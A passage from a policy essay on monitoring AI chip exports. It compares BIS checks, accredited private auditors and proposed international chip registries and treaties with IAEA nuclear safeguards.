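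Legal authority has not guaranteed good inspections. BIS checks some foreign buyers before it issues a license and others after delivery (Commerce Department OIG, 2026). The Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS was not effectively monitoring certain post-delivery checks in China and Hong Kong, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). BIS accepted the inspector general's recommendations.

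BIS is not neutral either. It is part of the Commerce Department, which authorized the large chip sales to the Gulf, so an inspector who found diversion there would embarrass senior officials. Foreign companies also worry about who will see their data. A Malaysian cloud company that gives BIS its customer list is giving it to the US government, and may never learn which other agencies have read it.

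### Accredited export auditors

The think tank IAPS has proposed that private firms do much of the checking for profit. Under the scheme Grunewald describes in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, the importer would hire and pay an audit firm accredited by BIS. Once BIS had approved its audit plan, the firm would visit the importer's data centers, compare the number of servers with the number that should be there, and inspect a few at random more closely. It would report any signs of a violation to BIS. BIS could penalize a firm that failed to carry out its plan.

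The auditors might come from the big accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS, or start-ups. BIS could require an audit as a condition of an ordinary license. It could also create a license exception for importers that hire an approved auditor, which would give honest buyers a reason to welcome audits. A Malaysian company, for example, could then import chips without applying for a license.

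IAPS estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided auditors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 per chip, around 0.005% of the purchase price. BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the program, and six to 14 people to run it.

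The cost comes to just under $3,000 per visit, which seems low for a team that has to fly in and test whether servers are real. Auditors with local offices might be able to do it for that amount. Even at $20,000 per visit, inspections would cost about $17 per chip, still a tiny fraction of the chip's price.

The detection rate is for a chip picked at random, and most chips are in large data centers that auditors would visit often. A smuggler could spread chips over many small sites, where a visit is much less likely, so the rate may overstate the chance of catching smuggled chips. BIS could respond by requiring a first visit to every new buyer, whatever its size.

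Auditors could check more than location. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that they review whether exporters screened their customers, and that auditors with local expertise compare a customer's stated use of computing power with company records in the customer's country. An auditor in Kuala Lumpur, for example, is more likely than an official in Washington to notice that a Malaysian company's registered address is a shop.

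#### Who chooses the auditor

An importer with something to hide will look for a lenient auditor, and an auditor that reports a violation may lose a client. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. IAPS's main safeguards are accreditation, approval of the audit plan and penalties for not following it. These would catch an auditor that skipped visits, but not one that made every visit and chose not to look closely.

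Other regulators accept that the audited company pays the auditor. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Approved auditor information*, which covers auditors of food exporters, states that payment does not in itself create a conflict of interest, but an exporter's direct employees may be barred from auditing that exporter. Barring them removes the most obvious conflict, but auditors still compete for repeat business.

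The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a stronger remedy in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other engineers repeat some measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

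BIS could copy all of this by collecting a standard fee from importers, assigning the auditors itself and revisiting one site in twenty. For a million chips, BIS would then make about 42 visits a year instead of 840. Importers could no longer shop for a cheap auditor, so the price might rise, but it could rise a lot and still be affordable.

Even honest auditors can miss diverted chips if they rely on information from the importer. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that end-use certificates and letters of assurance are the company's own statements, and that a company planning to divert goods will not admit it. Auditors therefore need independent evidence, such as BIS's shipping records, electricity bills or cryptographic replies from the chips.

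Audit firms would have little protection in a country that did not want them. In 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz, an American company that investigates businesses for clients, and detained five employees. Few audit firms would send local staff to count Nvidia chips in China for BIS without Beijing's agreement.

### Nuclear supply in return for inspection

Governments have the longest experience with this kind of bargain in the nuclear trade. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and check that countries did not turn it to military use. In 1968 they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for signature. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the treaty promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection, known as safeguards, of all their peaceful nuclear activities.

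Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes inspection a condition of trade. Members may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a country without recognized nuclear weapons status only if the material involved is under safeguards. This applies even if the buyer has not joined the treaty.

The condition left a large gap, because countries outside the treaty could buy a foreign reactor, let inspectors watch it and run a second, homemade reactor that nobody inspected. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, closed most of the gap by agreeing not to sell reactors, fuel and similar goods to these countries unless they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities.

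American license conditions don't cover a buyer's Chinese chips, so chip controls today resemble nuclear trade controls before 1992. A condition modeled on the 1992 rule would require a buyer to open all its large computing sites to monitors, whoever made the chips. That would close one of the biggest gaps in compute monitoring, but a buyer would accept it only if it valued American chips more than its privacy.

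#### How the agency keeps count

IAEA safeguards start with bookkeeping. A country declares its nuclear material and reports what enters and leaves each site, and inspectors compare the books with what they find:

Missing amount = opening stock + arrivals − departures − stock found

Suppose a data center applied this to chips. It starts the year with 10,000, receives 2,000 and sends 500 broken ones away, so inspectors should find 11,500. If they find 11,450, the operator has to explain what happened to the other 50.

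Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each one is a separate object with a serial number. Some plutonium sticks to pipes or dissolves in liquids, so a large plant always has some measurement error. That error matters because the IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for a possible bomb.

Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras in housings that reveal tampering. Avellar and Grunewald describe a newer system that adds laser scanners, which form an invisible boundary around the guarded items. To fool it, someone would have to falsify the video and the laser readings at the same time. A similar system around a hall of AI chips could reduce the number of visits, though engineers replace chips far more often than anyone moves stored nuclear fuel.

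#### Iraq's undeclared program

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material it declared. During the 1980s Iraq also ran a secret program to enrich uranium for weapons, partly in buildings at the same research center that the inspectors visited. The inspectors found the declared material in order. The program came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council imposed much more intrusive inspections.

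Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to a focus on routine checks of declared facilities. The IAEA responded by judging each country as a whole, using many kinds of information about its nuclear capabilities. In 1997 it also introduced a voluntary additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples.

An auditor who counts the chips at every address on an importer's list could repeat the mistake. The list needs checking against customs records, power consumption and tips from employees. Someone also needs the right to visit addresses that are not on it.

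#### India's exemption

India never joined the NPT, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. Under the group's 1992 rule, India could buy very little because it would not open its weapons facilities to inspection.

In September 2008 the group exempted India from the rule after heavy American pressure. India agreed to separate its civilian and military programs and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under safeguards. Supporters pointed out that inspectors would see more of India's program than before. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons, and that other countries had given up more and received no special treatment.

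The critics' second complaint matters most for chips. The supply condition was waived for India because the United States wanted India as a partner against China. Washington already makes separate chip deals with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so a common standard for AI chips would face the same pressure from the start. A buyer that expects an exemption has good reason to wait for one instead of accepting inspection.

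### Proposals for a chip registry and an international authority

Several researchers have tried to adapt the nuclear bargain to AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help members share the benefits of AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to join the agency, because parties to the agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant.

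Belfield would begin with a registry that tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction. It could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later, a paper trail would record who was responsible for each chip, and the last recorded holder would be accountable if it disappeared. That would solve much of the liability problem in today's sales chain. Only the last stage of the agreement would make supply depend on inspection.

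Countries that complied would get chips, and a country that had lost access could regain it by complying again. Belfield thinks the threat of losing access would work because advanced chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile. Only a few countries would need to found the scheme, since the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Belfield expected the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent the conditions if they did not yet regulate advanced AI effectively. Their leading AI companies have since won approvals directly from the US government. As long as rich buyers can get approvals this way, an agreement like Belfield's will appeal mainly to countries with less to offer.

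#### A global registry with national enforcement

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that chip factories report their output, the chips' technical details and their sales to an international body. A separate record would track each finished chip by a cryptographic identifier and list its owner, location and declared use. Certified auditors would visit large data centers, sometimes without notice.

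The international body would flag suspicious buyers but have no power to punish a country. National governments would then refuse export licenses, and they could also cut off software updates for the chips or tools for designing new ones. In return for taking part, a country would keep access to chips, updates and design tools, and poorer countries might get money or technical help to set up their own checks.

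Governments give up very little control under this arrangement, which makes it easier to join, but it also leaves them free to ignore a warning about a favored buyer. Publishing the number of warnings and how each government responded would at least embarrass those that ignored them.

#### A treaty between the United States and China

The most ambitious draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

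Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The limit is low so that a cheater who stayed below it would be unlikely to finish a banned run before someone noticed. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> 16-bit operations.

Members would control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, and could add sanctions. Countries that joined would get security benefits, access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and assurance that nobody else was building a system that the drafters believe could kill everyone. That assurance would matter far more than the chips to a government that shares this belief, but a government that doesn't would have to accept much stricter conditions than those under which it can often buy the same hardware now.

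Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty led by China. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors of its chip factories could work under an arrangement like the one between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA, which already allows the IAEA to inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites although Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

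#### What most of the proposals leave out

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. It counts seven that would keep a registry of chip locations and seven that would use on-site inspectors, but only three that would control exports of AI chips. Most of the proposals therefore describe how to check countries that have joined an agreement, but do not use the chip trade to get other countries to join.

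Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that export controls can also make monitoring easier by keeping AI chips concentrated in a few countries, so that fewer governments have to take part for it to succeed. They add that inspectors could start visiting data centers immediately, while checks built into chips will probably need better protection against tampering first.

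Better hardware might eventually make inspection attractive to the buyer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices that could confirm how a chip is being used, and suggests that many buyers in countries under suspicion would want to prove that they are complying with their license conditions. A Malaysian company could then show its own records to BIS instead of waiting to convince an inspector. But Ansari estimates that the most important mechanisms of this kind are six to eight years or more from wide use.

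### How well the nuclear comparison fits

There are far more chips than reactors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to a particular company, but had located only 15% in specific buildings. At IAPS's rate of 70 inspections per million chips each month, checking them all would take about 17,000 visits a year, several times as many as the IAEA makes. Getting permission for the visits would be much harder than paying for them, since the cost of around $50 million would be trivial for the industry.

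A registry would work better for new chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could track nearly every new chip from the factory, but that finding hidden chips becomes unworkable as violations require less computing power. Satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but a few hundred chips in an ordinary warehouse might escape notice for years. This is a good reason to start the registry soon, even if nobody has decided how to use it.

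Private companies own most of the chips, and both they and their customers have secrets to protect. Belfield notes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Inspecting randomly chosen racks, without looking at the data on them, would reduce this risk for AI companies but would also limit what the inspectors learned.

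Chips also become outdated much faster than nuclear plants, which can run for decades, so a supplier's threat to withhold new chips is stronger. But retired chips still work, and a company that sells thousands of them secondhand can spread a well-documented stock among many buyers nobody has checked.

The comparison with uranium is weakest when inspectors need to know how chips have been used. Most AI chips and most uranium serve harmless purposes, but uranium carries evidence of how it has been processed. Inspectors can measure how far a sample has been enriched, and dust wiped from a wall can reveal undeclared activity. A chip that has trained a dangerous model looks the same as one that has sorted photographs. Inspectors therefore have to watch the work as it happens or rely on logs, and both are more intrusive than counting chips.

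The amount of computing that matters also keeps shrinking, unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued for three years, 16 H100s could do what took more than 400 before. This is why their proposed treaty would restrict AI research as well as chips, which would make it much harder for governments to accept.

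The AI chip supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one. Belfield reports that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A few governments could therefore enforce a condition on chip supply without waiting for a universal treaty, at least until Chinese factories can offer buyers a real alternative.

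Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and governments would have to build a partial system that they could expand quickly once they agreed to. Export audits and a chip registry could begin such a system. They are worth having even if no treaty follows, because they would also catch smugglers.

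### Whether other countries could trust a body run by the supplier

If BIS ran the registry, the same government would judge a buyer's compliance, decide whether the buyer got more chips and collect intelligence from its records. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that gives this much control to the few states that produce them. The IAEA, by contrast, works with the consent of the countries it inspects and cannot shut down their reactors remotely.

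Moving the registry to Geneva or Vienna would not be enough if the United States could still refuse chips to a country that had passed every inspection. Article IV of the NPT gives members a firmer assurance, at least on paper, by recognizing their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committing them to help one another develop it. A chip agreement would need a similar promise that countries in good standing can buy chips. The United States would then lose a bargaining tool that successive administrations have used freely, which may be a bigger obstacle than any technical problem.

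It would also help if American data centers accepted the same inspectors. One precedent is President Johnson's 1967 offer to open American civilian nuclear sites to the IAEA, made partly to answer complaints that inspection would put other countries' industries at a disadvantage. The offer excluded sites of direct importance to national security, and the agency has since inspected only a few of the rest. Even so, the offer made the Non-Proliferation Treaty easier for countries such as West Germany and Japan to accept.

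Sharing control with a rival creates a different problem. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an executive council of the United States and China would approve inspections of suspicious sites by consensus. On its face, this would let either government block an inspection of its own territory. The other would still have its satellites and spies, and could treat the refusal as a warning. But the smaller countries in the agreement would have no vote on the council and no satellites of that quality.

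A more modest arrangement could start with countries that already want American chips. BIS and the Malaysian government, for example, could accredit the same audit firms and receive the same reports at the same time. Neither could then hide an awkward finding from the other, and Malaysia would not have to rely on the US government's account of what was in Malaysian data centers. Malaysian officials might still warn a well-connected company before a visit, so BIS would have to keep the right to choose the date.
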